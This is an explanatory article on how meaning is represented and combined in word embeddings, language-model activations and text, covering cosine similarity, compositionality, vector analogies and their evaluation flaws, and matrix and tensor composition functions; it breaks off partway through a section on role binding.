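# Operating on meaning in embedding vectors and in readable text

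## Operating on meaning in words and in vectors

People operate on meaning when they join two statements, deny one, or work out what two descriptions have in common. A computer can do the same kind of work on ordinary text, taking in sentences and producing a new one, or on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that a trained model assigns to a word, sentence or longer text so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Arithmetic on these vectors sometimes changes the meaning in a sensible way. For example, king − man + woman gives a vector close to the one for queen. Calculating with vectors takes little compute, but people can't see what a vector means by looking at it, as they can with a sentence in a language they know.

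### Embeddings and activations

Embeddings are based on an observation linguists made in the 1950s that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this distributional hypothesis with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word might read that ongchoi has leaves, is sauteed with garlic and is served over rice. If the reader has seen "spinach" and "chard" in similar contexts, they will guess correctly that ongchoi is a leafy green (it is water spinach).

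A program can make the same guess by counting. For each word it records how often other words turn up within, say, four words on either side. These are some of the counts that Jurafsky and Martin give from Wikipedia:

| Word | Times near "computer" | Times near "sugar" |
|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 13 |

Each row is a small vector. The simplest way to compare two rows is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. For "cherry" and "strawberry" that gives 2 × 0 + 25 × 19 = 475. For "cherry" and "digital" it gives 2 × 1670 + 25 × 4 = 3,440, which would make a cherry more like "digital" than like a strawberry. The trouble, as Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, points out, is that long vectors inflate the dot product, and "digital" has a very long one because it appears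 near "computer" so often. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing the dot product by both lengths, where the length |v| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The vectors for "cherry", "strawberry" and "digital" have lengths of about 25.08, 19 and 1670. The cosine of "cherry" and "strawberry" is 475 / (25.08 × 19), or 0.997, and the cosine of "cherry" and "digital" is 0.08. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

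A full count vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 entries, and most are zero. Later methods learn much shorter vectors by prediction. *Semantics and deep learning* (Abzianidze, Bylinina and Paperno, 2023) describes a model that takes a word such as "scientific" and scores every other word as its possible neighbour, with "approach" scoring high and "with" scoring low. The model computes all these scores from one compact vector, and training adjusts the numbers in the vector until the predictions improve. Words that appear near similar words require similar predictions, so they end up with similar vectors. One version of GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, has 50 numbers per word. Learned vectors lack the named columns of the table above. The first number in GloVe's vector for "government", for example, is 0.388, and in general no single feature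 of meaning corresponds to such a number.

Whole texts need a further step, because the meaning of a sentence depends on more than its separate words. Current language models, called transformers, split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Bau Lab's tutorial *Understanding Transformer Internals* presents this process as a grid with one vector, called an activation, for each token at each layer. At each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information between positions. In a toy example from Abzianidze and colleagues, "the cat is sitting", the vector at "is" takes 86 percent of its update from "cat", so the activation there carries information about the animal as well as the verb.

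A text embedding and an activation are both lists of numbers, and a program can make an embedding from activations, for instance by using the final vector at the last token to represent the whole text. An embedding summarises a complete text, and developers train embedding models so that distances between embeddings reflect how similar the texts are in meaning. An activation is an intermediate state at one layer and one position, computed on the way to predicting the next token. Next-token training does not directly reward a model for keeping the activations of similar texts close together, so a high cosine similarity between two activations is weaker evidence of shared meaning than a high cosine similarity between two embeddings.

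### Compositionality and entailment

Explanations of how smaller meanings combine into larger ones usually start from the principle of compositionality, which is that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts together determine what the whole means. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example "the kitten sleeps quietly". The meanings of "the" and "kitten" combine to give the meaning of the subject, those of "sleeps" and "quietly" give the meaning of the predicate, and these two results combine to give the meaning of the sentence. Structure matters because the same words can combine in different ways. In "big dogs and cats", "big" may describe only the dogs or both the dogs and the cats.

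Philosophers often credit the principle to the nineteenth-century German logician Gottlob Frege, but the credit is uncertain. The Gradient's *How to Stop Worrying About Compositionality* notes that a rival idea is also attributed to him, the context principle, which holds that words have meaning only as parts of sentences. Sentences like "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam" make this idea plausible, because the reader needs the rest of the sentence to know that the crane is a machine and not a bird.

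The modern form comes from the logician Richard Montague, who in 1970 stated it as a relation between two sets of rules. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), let F be a rule of grammar that builds an expression out of the parts e₁ to eₖ, and let m assign meanings to expressions. The language is compositional if every such F has a partner G, working on meanings, with

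m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

Let F be the operation that joins a noun phrase to a verb phrase, as in "Caesar conquered Gaul". We can build the sentence with F and then look up its meaning, or we can look up the meanings of "Caesar" and "conquered Gaul" and combine them with the operation G on meanings. In a compositional language, both methods give the same meaning.

A part can therefore affect the whole only through what m preserves. If "the kitten ate the treat" and "the treat was eaten by the kitten" have the same meaning, no later operation on that meaning can depend on whether the kitten or the treat was the subject. Likewise, if a model gives two texts identical embeddings, no arithmetic on those embeddings can distinguish the texts.

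The principle also has a well-known weakness. The computer scientist Wlodek Zadrozny argued in 1994 that one can recast any assignment of meanings as a compositional one if the meanings may be abstract enough and G may be any function. If so, requiring only that some G exist excludes almost nothing. Limits on G give the requirement its content, and this point applies strongly to vectors too.

Besides a way to build meanings, we need a stricter way to compare them than similarity, and entailment provides one. Abzianidze and colleagues adopt the definition that A entails B if and only if B is true in every case where A is true. "A cat is sitting on a chair" entails "a cat is sitting", but not the reverse, since the cat may be sitting on the floor. Cosine similarity alone cannot capture this asymmetry, because cos(v, w) always equals cos(w, v). Two sentences can have very high cosine similarity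 whether one entails the other, contradicts it, or has no logical bearing on it.

### Two kinds of operation and a test of whether they agree

A vector operation is a function that takes one or more vectors and returns a vector. Examples include addition, rotation, and a small network trained to imitate the union or difference of two sentences. A text operation takes one or more texts and returns a text, and is defined by the intended change in meaning. Text operations are either rule-governed or model-executed. A rule-governed operation follows explicit rules on words, syntax or a parsed graph, and a person can inspect every step. A model-executed operation is stated in words ("write one sentence that contains everything in these two") and carried out by a language model, so a person can read only the inputs and the output.

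Montague's equation suggests how to compare the two media. Let enc be an encoder, the model that turns a text into its embedding. Let f act on texts and g on vectors. The two operations agree on texts a and b if

enc(f(a, b)) ≈ g(enc(a), enc(b))

The left side operates on the texts and then encodes the result, while the right side encodes the texts and then operates on the vectors. The agreement test compares the two results. It has the same form as the compositionality equation, except that embeddings replace meanings and the equality is approximate.

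Let a = "The kitten sleeps" and b = "The puppy barks", and let f join two sentences with "and". The text route produces "The kitten sleeps and the puppy barks". Suppose the encoder maps this sentence to (6, 4), a to (4, 1) and b to (1, 3), where all the numbers are invented. Let g be addition. The vector route gives (4, 1) + (1, 3) = (5, 4). The cosine between (5, 4) and (6, 4) is 0.996, which looks like a clear pass.

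This result is less clear than it looks, because the embedding of "The kitten sleeps" alone already has a cosine of 0.94 with the embedding of the joined sentence. Someone who ignored the puppy altogether would also score well, so an agreement score means little without such a baseline.

The same g may also pass the test for a different text operation. Changing "and" to "or" changes the meaning a good deal, since the new sentence entails neither that the kitten sleeps nor that the puppy barks. Addition still returns (5, 4), because its inputs are the same. If the encoder also puts the "or" sentence at about (6, 4), addition passes the test for both operations because the encoder has blurred the difference between them. Agreement can therefore reflect a good g or a coarse enc, so a careful experiment includes pairs of texts that should get different vectors.

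Zadrozny's point also applies here. If no two texts share exactly the same embedding, a g that is just a giant table of the right answer for every pair always satisfies the equation perfectly. Such a table explains nothing and doesn't help with a new pair. The test is informative when g is simple, or when researchers fit g on some texts and try it on others. It also requires a reliable f. Joining two texts with "and" is easy to do correctly, but stating what two paragraphs have in common is not, and if f makes an error, g is judged against a wrong answer.

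### Where the parts go

A reader can find both original sentences in "The kitten sleeps and the puppy barks", but can't recover (4, 1) and (1, 3) by looking at their sum, (5, 4). The philosopher Tim van Gelder defined terms for this difference in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989). He used them in a better-known article, *Compositionality* (1990), to answer critics who held that neural networks cannot represent structured things.

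Composition is concatenative if the whole literally contains each of its parts, as the formula (P&Q) contains a P and a Q. Composition is merely functional if the whole need not contain its parts, but there are general and reliable processes for building the whole and breaking it down again. Van Gelder's example is Gödel numbering, a scheme from logic that gives every formula its own whole number. If the negation sign has the number 3 and P has the number 5, the scheme uses these as exponents of successive primes, so "not P" becomes 2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944. Neither 3 nor 5 appears among the digits of 1944, but both can be recovered by factorising it and counting three twos and five threes.

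Ferrone and Zanzotto (2020), in *Symbolic, Distributed, and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, explain that text can be read directly because putting words in a row leaves each word unchanged. A reader can recognise the words and work out the sentence's meaning from them. A vector cannot be read this way because encoding a text alters its symbols, and every later matrix multiplication alters them again, until it is unclear whether anything in the numbers still corresponds to a given word.

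Embeddings may also fall short of functional composition. Van Gelder required a reliable way to recover the parts from the whole, and Gödel numbers have one because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. Vector addition does not guarantee one, because different pairs of vectors can have the same sum. For example, (5, 4) is both (4, 1) + (1, 3) and (3, 3) + (2, 1). This ambiguity may be much smaller in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where real texts occupy only some of the positions, but only experiments can show how much smaller.

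Ferrone and Zanzotto cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued in 1992 that a system can operate on a representation with hidden parts as a whole, without first extracting the part it needs. This advantage is largely why vector operations are fast, but it also means that a person can't read any of the intermediate steps in a chain of them.

### Performing an operation, reading its result, and checking it

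Three questions about an operation on meaning are easy to confuse: whether a program can perform it, whether a person can read the output, and whether reading the output shows that the operation was done correctly.

A program can add any two vectors with the same number of entries, even the embeddings of a recipe and a tax form, so getting a result does not show that the result is meaningful. To read the result, someone must search for a known text whose embedding lies nearby, or use a decoder, a model that generates text from a vector. Verbalizers, the decoders that describe a language model's activations in words, are recent; BLOPIG's *Peering Inside the Black Box* reports that Anthropic released one built on its Claude models in May 2026. If a decoded sentence is wrong, the error may come from the addition or the decoder, and a reader cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

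The output of a text operation is readable from the start, so a reader may mistake a clear sentence for a correct one. Suppose a language model is asked to join the two sentences about the kitten and the puppy, and it returns "The kitten and the puppy are asleep". The sentence is clear and grammatical, and someone who sees only the output has no reason to doubt it. Testing entailment against the inputs reveals two errors. The output does not entail "The puppy barks", so part of one input has been lost, and it adds the claim that the puppy is asleep, which neither input supports.

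A reader can check the output against the inputs in seconds for two short sentences. For two paragraphs, the reader has to check that the inputs support each claim in the output, and then that the output hasn't dropped any claim in the inputs. If a text operation follows rules, a reader can also verify that each step followed its rule, but this doesn't show whether the rules suit the intended change in meaning.

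## Word analogies as vector subtraction and addition

The king − man + woman example completes the single-word analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen." Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) reported it in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* and found that other relations also have their own characteristic vector difference, which they called an offset.

In the agreement test, f replaces a male word with its female counterpart, and g adds one fixed vector, which is one of the simplest vector operations.

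### The rule and the standard questions

Write the analogy as "a is to b as c is to what?". The rule chooses the word w that maximises

cos(w, b − a + c)

and does not allow a, b or c as answers. Suppose that an embedding model has only three dimensions and five words, with these made-up vectors. For a = man, b = king and c = woman, the sum is (4, 1, 6) − (5, 1, 1) + (5, 3, 1) = (4, 3, 6).

| Word | Invented vector | Cosine with (4, 3, 6) |
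|---|---|---|
| man | (5, 1, 1) | 0.71 |
| woman | (5, 3, 1) | 0.76 |
| castle | (0, 1, 6) | 0.82 |
| queen | (3, 5, 5) | 0.95 |
| king | (4, 1, 6) | 0.97 |

The rule answers "queen", because "king" has a higher cosine but is one of the excluded words.

Researchers usually measure the method on the Google analogy dataset, which comes from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013). According to *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods* (2018), it has 19,544 questions, of which 8,869 concern semantic relations such as country and currency, and 10,675 concern word forms such as "dancing" and "danced". The questions are spread very unevenly across 14 categories. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) lists 4,524 questions in the larger of two categories on capital cities and only 506 on gender.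 The larger capitals category makes up about a quarter of the dataset, and the gender relation, as in king and queen, less than 3 percent, so an overall score mostly reflects relations other than gender.

### Why equal context ratios give equal offsets

The training of these vectors does not aim at analogies. The program learns only from which words occur near which others, so an explanation has to start from those frequencies. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

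PMI(w, x) = log [p(w, x) / (p(w) p(x))]

Here p(w, x) is the probability of finding w and x within a few words of each other. PMI is zero if they appear together as often as they would by chance, and positive if more often. Since p(w, x)/p(w) is p(x|w), the probability of x near a given w, we can also write PMI as log [p(x|w)/p(x)].

Word2vec, the program from the 2013 work, learns two vectors for every word: v for the word itself and u for the word when it serves as context for another. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 what these vectors approximate. As Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, restate the result, word2vec's training objective reaches its optimum when

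v(w) · u(x) = PMI(w, x) − log k

where k is the number of random word pairs that the program sees for each real pair. Now subtract the equation for "man" from the equation for "king". Both log k and p(x) cancel, which leaves

(v(king) − v(man)) · u(x) = log [p(x|king) / p(x|man)]

The same subtraction for "queen" and "woman" gives log [p(x|queen) / p(x|woman)]. If the two ratios are equal for every context word x, the two vector differences have the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors also span the whole space, the differences must be equal, so v(king) − v(man) = v(queen) − v(woman). Rearranging gives v(queen) = v(king) − v(man) + v(woman).

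The argument depends mostly on the assumption of equal ratios. If "throne" is 40 times as common near "king" as near "man", it must also be 40 times as common near "queen" as near "woman", and the same must hold, with other ratios, for every word in the vocabulary. Real text won't satisfy this exactly, because some words, such as "bee", are common near "queen" for reasons that don't apply to "king".

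The derivation also treats the dot products as exact. A table of PMI values for 50,000 words has 50,000 rows and columns, and vectors with a few hundred numbers can only approximate it. Allen and Hospedales assume that the compression roughly preserves sums, but they don't prove this for word2vec. Rare words cause another difficulty. If two words never appear together in the training text, the estimated probability of the pair is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The requirement that the context vectors span the space is the least troubling, because there are far more context words than dimensions.

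Some earlier explanations also assume that each word's two vectors are equal. Allen and Hospedales reject this assumption for typical text because it would require the PMI table to have no negative eigenvalues, and real tables do have them. The derivation above doesn't need the assumption.

Allen and Hospedales go on to calculate what remains when the assumptions hold only roughly. They add an error term to the equation for v(queen), and part of it is the paraphrase error, which for each context word x is

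log [p(x|queen, man) / p(x|king, woman)]

One part of the error is small if the words found near "queen" and "man" together are about as common near "king" and "woman" together. The rest comes from statistical dependence within each pair. For example, "king" and "woman" may appear together more often than they would by chance. If "queen" and "man" do so to a similar degree, these contributions largely cancel. Allen and Hospedales calculated the total error on a small text corpus and found that it was smallest for "queen", as the theory predicts.

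However, they define an analogy by a condition on neighbouring words. Their proof shows how a regularity in text produces a regularity in vectors, but it does not explain why the relations people recognise should produce that regularity in text.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for these analogies in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. In their model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine. Each attribute independently multiplies p(x|word), the probability that another word x appears nearby, by its own factor. "King" and "man" differ only in the royal attribute, as do "queen" and "woman". All other factors cancel in p(x|king)/p(x|man) and p(x|queen)/p(x|woman), so the two ratios are exactly equal.

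The model also explains why the logarithm in PMI helps. The logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum with one term per attribute, so with d attributes, about d dimensions are enough to complete every analogy in the model correctly. Without the logarithm, combinations of attributes take up further dimensions, and accuracy can fall as the vectors gain dimensions. Korchinski and colleagues also tested vectors built from Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words, and the logarithmic version completed more analogies than the raw one.

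Korchinski and colleagues set to zero the Wikipedia co-occurrence counts between the two words of every pair in a category, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", and analogy accuracy hardly dropped. In the model, this is because the feminine meaning of "queen" is reflected in its counts with thousands of other words, and the deleted counts are a tiny share of the table.

The model is still a large simplification. Korchinski and colleagues mention complications such as words with several senses, like "bank", and attributes that form a hierarchy. "Queen" also has several senses, including the bee and the chess piece.

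### The excluded input words

In the made-up example, the word nearest to the sum was "king", and the rule returned "queen" only because it excludes the input words. Real embeddings behave similarly. When Linzen allowed all words as answers, the nearest word was c in 93 percent of cases and b in another 5 percent. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) ran the same comparison in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Accuracy on the Google dataset fell from 0.74 to 0.21 when the inputs were allowed as answers.

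A variant by Levy and Goldberg fell less, from 0.75 to 0.47. It multiplies and divides the cosines instead of adding and subtracting them, choosing the w with the highest cos(w, b) cos(w, c) / cos(w, a), so that one large cosine cannot dominate the score.

Linzen found that the word nearest to b − a + c was usually c, while Nissim and colleagues more often got b, perhaps because the two studies used different embeddings. Either can happen, depending on which words have similar vectors. In king − man + woman, the vectors for "man" and "woman" are similar and nearly cancel, so the result stays close to "king" (b). In shorter − short + new, "shorter" and "short" nearly cancel, so the result stays close to "new" (c).

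Linzen grants that a person solving an analogy would probably exclude the input words too. But excluding them can produce the right answer even when the offset contributes nothing. If the nearest other word to "banana" is "bananas", any small offset will seem to turn the singular into the plural.

To see how often this happens, Linzen tried a baseline that ignores a and b and returns the nearest neighbour of c. It was right 70 percent of the time on plurals. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which should lead away from the answer, was right 45 percent of the time. The baselines did poorly on superlatives such as "worst", so success there is better evidence of a consistent offset.

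The full rule beat the baselines overall, but higher accuracy did not mean a larger margin. With vectors trained on two words of context on either side, its accuracy was 0.53, which was 0.42 above the nearest-neighbour baseline. With ten words on either side, its accuracy rose to 0.58, but the margin shrank to 0.33. Choosing embeddings by accuracy alone would therefore favour the ten-word vectors, even though they give weaker evidence for offsets.

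Accuracy also varied between relations, from 0.13 to 0.90. It was high for capitals and comparatives but low for currencies and for turning adjectives into adverbs, so neither factual nor grammatical relations were consistently easier.

Linzen then reversed the questions. If the vectors for cities and states differ by a consistent offset, a program should be able to go from Illinois to Chicago as easily as from Chicago to Illinois. Reversing the questions reduced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.17 for US cities and from 0.90 to 0.53 for common capitals. The average loss was 0.11. Across categories, these changes had a correlation of 0.72 with the changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline. In *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) also found that the offset method and two better-performing alternatives depend on how similar the vectors are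 to begin with, and they argued against using the offset method as a benchmark.

Excluding the input words as possible answers has also misled people about social bias. Researchers have often quoted analogies such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" as evidence that embeddings contain stereotypes. Nissim and colleagues reproduced "homemaker" with the exclusion, but got "computer programmer" when they allowed input words as answers. For "he is to doctor as she is to what?", they got "nurse" with the exclusion and "doctor" without it. They accept that embeddings contain human biases, but argue that a program's failure to answer "doctor" is not evidence of bias when the program cannot give that answer.

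### Relations that no single offset fits

For some relations, arithmetic rules out a consistent offset, however good the vectors are. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) gives opposites as an example. If adding o turns "possible" into "impossible", then adding o again must turn "impossible" back into "possible", because each word is the opposite of the other. So o + o = 0, and o must be zero.

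Relations that map many words to one have a similar problem. If Chicago + o = Illinois and Springfield + o = Illinois, then Chicago and Springfield must have the same vector, so the offsets cannot be equal if the two vectors differ. A program can still get many such questions right, because its result only has to be closer to the answer than to any other permitted word.

*Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared offsets between word vectors with people's ratings of how similar two relations are. The offsets matched the ratings better for some kinds of relation than for others.

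### Word arithmetic inside language models

Word2vec assigns each word one fixed vector, while a language model computes a series of activations that carry much more than the word's meaning. Still, there is evidence that language models also use this kind of addition. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters on prompts that ask for capital cities, past tenses or capitalised words. On a variety of these tasks, a key step amounts to adding a vector to the activation, typically in one of the feedforward networks that alternate with attention. They found this only when the model had to recall something from its training, and the models used a different mechanism when the answer was already in the prompt.

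Feucht and colleagues tested whether word2vec's subtraction and addition also work on the activations of Llama-2-7b, a model with 7 billion parameters. Many words consist of several tokens, so they used the activation at each word's last token, by which point the model could have combined the tokens. They also put a fixed phrase before each word to clarify its sense, such as "She travelled to" for places. With these raw activations, analogies like Athens − Greece + China = Beijing were correct 47 percent of the time.

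They attributed the low score to interference. The activation for "boat" encodes that boats float, that the word is a singular noun and that it starts with a "b", and only some of this matters for a given analogy. To separate the meaning from the spelling, they used attention heads, the parallel units within a model's attention layers. Two matrices in each head, V and O, determine what it copies from one position to another. In earlier work, Feucht and other colleagues had identified concept heads, which copy a word's meaning, and token heads, which copy its exact tokens.

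Feucht and colleagues added up the products OV for the 80 strongest concept heads to get a single matrix L. They multiplied every activation by L before doing the arithmetic, so the calculation became

L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China ≈ L·Beijing

Accuracy rose from 47 to 80 percent. On capitals, this matched the model's accuracy when Feucht and colleagues gave it five worked examples and asked for the answer directly. A matrix built from token heads similarly improved accuracy on spelling. On the project's website, Feucht and colleagues report that accuracy on analogies such as coding − code + dance = dancing rose from about 30 percent with raw activations to about 80 percent after the transformation. Either matrix worked for turning singular nouns into plurals, but only the token matrix worked for adding the verb ending in "searches", presumably because that ending has more to do with agreement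 than with meaning.

These percentages are not directly comparable with Linzen's. The program chose only among the words in the task, which is much easier than choosing from a full vocabulary. But the input words were apparently allowed as answers, because many of the errors consisted of returning one of them. Language models therefore still make this error, though less often with the right transformation.

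The paper's title uses the word "subspace" loosely, because a true projection onto a subspace discards some directions entirely and L does not. Feucht (2026) acknowledges this in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*. When Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest of the 4,096 directions in L, accuracy stayed about the same, so a small part of the space is enough for these analogies.

### Building word forms from a base word

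An offset taken from one pair of words also contains whatever is peculiar to that pair. Averaging over many pairs reduces this problem. Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025), in *Vocab Diet*, did so for the forms of words. For a change t, such as the past tense, they collected the set R of all pairs like "walk" and "walked" in a model's vocabulary and calculated

o(t) = (1/|R|) Σ (v(changed form) − v(base form))

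The result is a transformation vector, which they then added to other base words. They wanted to free up entries in a model's vocabulary, which has a separate entry for each common form of a word. In GPT-4's vocabulary, the 24,600 English words with their own entry reduce to 14,300 base forms. If "walked" can be represented as "walk" plus a past-tense vector, its entry can be used for another word.

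To test the vectors, Reif and colleagues replaced a word's usual input vector with the sum and had the model put that vector into words. They counted a test as a success if the model produced the intended form. The table shows some of their English results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. "Early layers" means that the intended form appeared in at least one of the first ten layers.

| Change | In vocabulary: input vector | In vocabulary: early layers | Outside vocabulary: input vector | Outside vocabulary: early layers |
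|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letter | 80% | 89% | 72% | 85% |
| Plural noun | 92% | 96% | 30% | 56% |
| Past tense | 71% | 81% | 9% | 29% |
| Comparative | 40% | 83% | 3% | 36% |
| Derived word ("walkable") | 31% | 45% | 0% | 3% |

The columns for words outside the vocabulary are the harder test. Words in the vocabulary were used to compute the average offset, so their scores partly measure how well the vectors fit the data they came from. The model normally receives the other words in several pieces and had never received them as single vectors. It is remarkable that a sum produces any of them, but the past tense worked for only 29 percent, even with ten layers to choose from.

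Derived words failed almost completely. The model often returned the base word, as the analogy rule sometimes does. For example, adding the vector for "-able" to "walk" gave "walk". The vectors may be poor estimates, because the vocabulary contained few derived words to average over and only three with "un-", or these changes in meaning may not correspond to a single direction.

Results also differed between languages. With another model, 35 percent of Spanish verb forms outside the vocabulary were correct at the input, compared with 16 percent of English ones.

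In the published version, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2026) report that the method frees 10 to 40 percent of vocabulary entries across five languages, with minimal impact on performance in other tasks. They left the main model unchanged but trained small added modules to work with the composed words, so the result does not come from addition alone.

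## Combining words into phrases while keeping word order

Word analogies operate on single words. To represent a phrase, a program needs a composition function, which takes the vectors of two or more words and returns one vector for the whole phrase. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are hard for such a function because they contain the same words but describe different events. "Fake gun" is also hard, because a fake gun looks like a gun but doesn't fire, so the adjective has to cancel part of the noun's meaning.

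### Adding and multiplying word vectors

The most common composition function is addition, p = u + v. With the invented vectors dog = (4, 1), bites = (2, 2) and man = (1, 4), addition gives (7, 7) for both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". It also gives the same vector to two long sentences in an example by the psychologist Thomas Landauer and colleagues, which Mitchell and Lapata (2010) repeat in *Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics*. The sentences use exactly the same words, but in one an office worker with a drinking problem "hit the bottle", and in the other an office manager hits a sales worker with a bottle.

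Weighted addition, p = αu + βv, separates "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". If the word before the verb counts double, the first becomes (11, 8) and the second becomes (8, 11). But their cosine is still 0.95, and the difference between them is dog − man. A text that mentions dogs more often than men would shift in the same direction, so you can't tell from the vector whether the dog did the biting or was just mentioned more often.

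The most general additive function replaces the weights with matrices, p = Au + Bv. This preserves word order much better, because A and B can transform the two word vectors in quite different ways. But it still can't handle "fake gun", because the effect of "fake" doesn't depend on the noun. For any A and B, the difference between "fake gun" and "real gun" is A(fake − real), and so is the difference between "fake passport" and "real passport". A fake gun doesn't fire and a fake passport doesn't get its holder across a border, so the same difference can't be right for both.

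Element-wise multiplication multiplies the matching entries, pᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Mitchell and Lapata illustrate it with invented counts for "practical", (0, 6, 2, 10, 4), and "difficulty", (1, 8, 4, 4, 0). The product is (0, 48, 8, 40, 0), which is large only where both words have large counts. Because zero times anything is zero, a vector for "fake" with a zero in the entry for firing bullets would remove that property from "gun". For the same reason, it couldn't add the property of being an imitation if "gun" has a zero in that entry. Multiplication also ignores word order, so it gives (8, 8) for both sentences about the dog.

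To compare such functions, Mitchell and Lapata asked volunteers to rate how similar two phrases are on a scale from 1 to 7. They analysed ratings from 204 people for 108 pairs of each of three kinds of phrase, such as "vast amount" and "large quantity". Blacoe and Lapata (2012), in *A Comparison of Vector-based Representations for Semantic Composition*, then calculated how well the cosines between composed vectors correlate with these ratings:

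| Word vectors | Function | Adjective and noun | Two nouns | Verb and object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Addition | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Counts | Multiplication | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Learned | Addition | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Learned | Multiplication | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Individual raters correlated with the rest of their group at only 0.51 to 0.55, so multiplying count vectors comes close to human agreement on the first two kinds of phrase.

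Multiplication probably suits the count vectors because each entry is p(x|w)/p(x), the ratio whose logarithm is PMI, so multiplying two entries is the same as adding their PMI values. Word2vec's dot products already approximate PMI minus a constant, so adding two word2vec vectors has much the same effect as multiplying two count vectors. This explanation fits Blacoe and Lapata's learned vectors only loosely, because they came from an older program. Multiplying learned vectors entry by entry has no such justification. Rotating the space changes the products but leaves every cosine between words unchanged, and Mitchell and Lapata also count this dependence on the choice of axes as a drawback.

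Blacoe and Lapata also tried a neural network that combines words step by step along a parse tree to take account of syntax. It scored no higher than 0.31 on any kind of phrase, and they concluded that simple methods are best. But the comparison could hardly show a benefit from tracking word order, because the two phrases in every pair had the same construction and an adjective always came before its noun.

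### Adjectives as matrices and verbs as tensors

In 2010 Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli proposed that only nouns should be vectors, and that an adjective should be a matrix that multiplies them, p = Mv. Suppose the three entries of a noun vector stand for being gun-shaped, firing bullets and being an imitation, and gun = (5, 5, 0). Let the rows of the matrix for "fake" be (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Then "fake gun" is (5, 0, 5). The first row keeps the shape, the second removes the firing, and the third makes anything gun-shaped count as an imitation. Element-wise multiplication can't do the last step, because it corresponds to a matrix with zeros everywhere off the diagonal.

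Baroni and Zamparelli obtained the matrices by regression. If a phrase is frequent enough, a program can collect a context vector for it as if it were a single word. With such vectors for many phrases containing "fake", the program looks for the matrix that best turns the noun vectors into the phrase vectors. But if each noun vector has 300 numbers, each adjective matrix has 90,000, and a rare adjective won't appear with enough nouns to estimate them well.

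Even a well-estimated matrix treats a given property the same way for every noun. A fake candle with a small electric bulb still gives light, while a fake lamp on a stage set may give none. If giving light is a single direction in the space, one matrix for "fake" must keep it for both nouns or reduce it for both, unless the nouns' other properties can compensate.

A transitive verb combines with two nouns, so a matrix that takes one noun and returns a vector is not enough. The framework that Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark set out in 2010 uses grammar to determine what shape each word should have. A noun has the type n. A transitive verb has the type nʳ s nˡ, which means that it needs a noun on its left and a noun on its right to make a sentence, s. In "dog bites man" the types are

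n (nʳ s nˡ) n

Each n cancels with the neighbouring nʳ or nˡ, leaving s, so the words form a grammatical sentence. The framework then carries out the same steps on vectors. A verb is a tensor, here an array of numbers with three indices, and each cancellation is a multiplication followed by a sum:

sₖ = Σᵢⱼ subjectᵢ Vᵢₖⱼ objectⱼ

In a small example, the meaning of a sentence can be a single number that measures how typical the event is. The tensor for "bites" is then a 2 × 2 table. Suppose its only non-zero entry is a 1 that multiplies the subject's first number by the object's second. With dog = (4, 1) and man = (1, 4), "dog bites man" gives 4 × 4 = 16 and "man bites dog" gives 1 × 1 = 1. Word order affects the result because the subject and object have different indices. An adjective has the type n nˡ, which makes it a matrix, so this framework treats "fake gun" just as Baroni and Zamparelli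 do.

If noun and sentence vectors each have 300 numbers, every transitive verb needs a tensor of 27 million. Mitchell and Lapata point out that an earlier version of the framework, from 2008, had no method for estimating the tensors and no experiments. According to Blacoe and Lapata, later implementations scored about the same as element-wise multiplication on phrase similarity. The framework also puts words of different types in different spaces, so a program can't directly take the cosine between a noun and an adjective.

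### Binding words to roles

Another way to keep the order is to leave every word as a vector and attach a label that says what role it plays. This operation is binding. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced a version of it in 1990 that uses tensor products, and Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, gives a compact account of the theory. Each role has its own vector. If a structure has words f₁, f₂, … in roles r₁, r₂, …, its representation is

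f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

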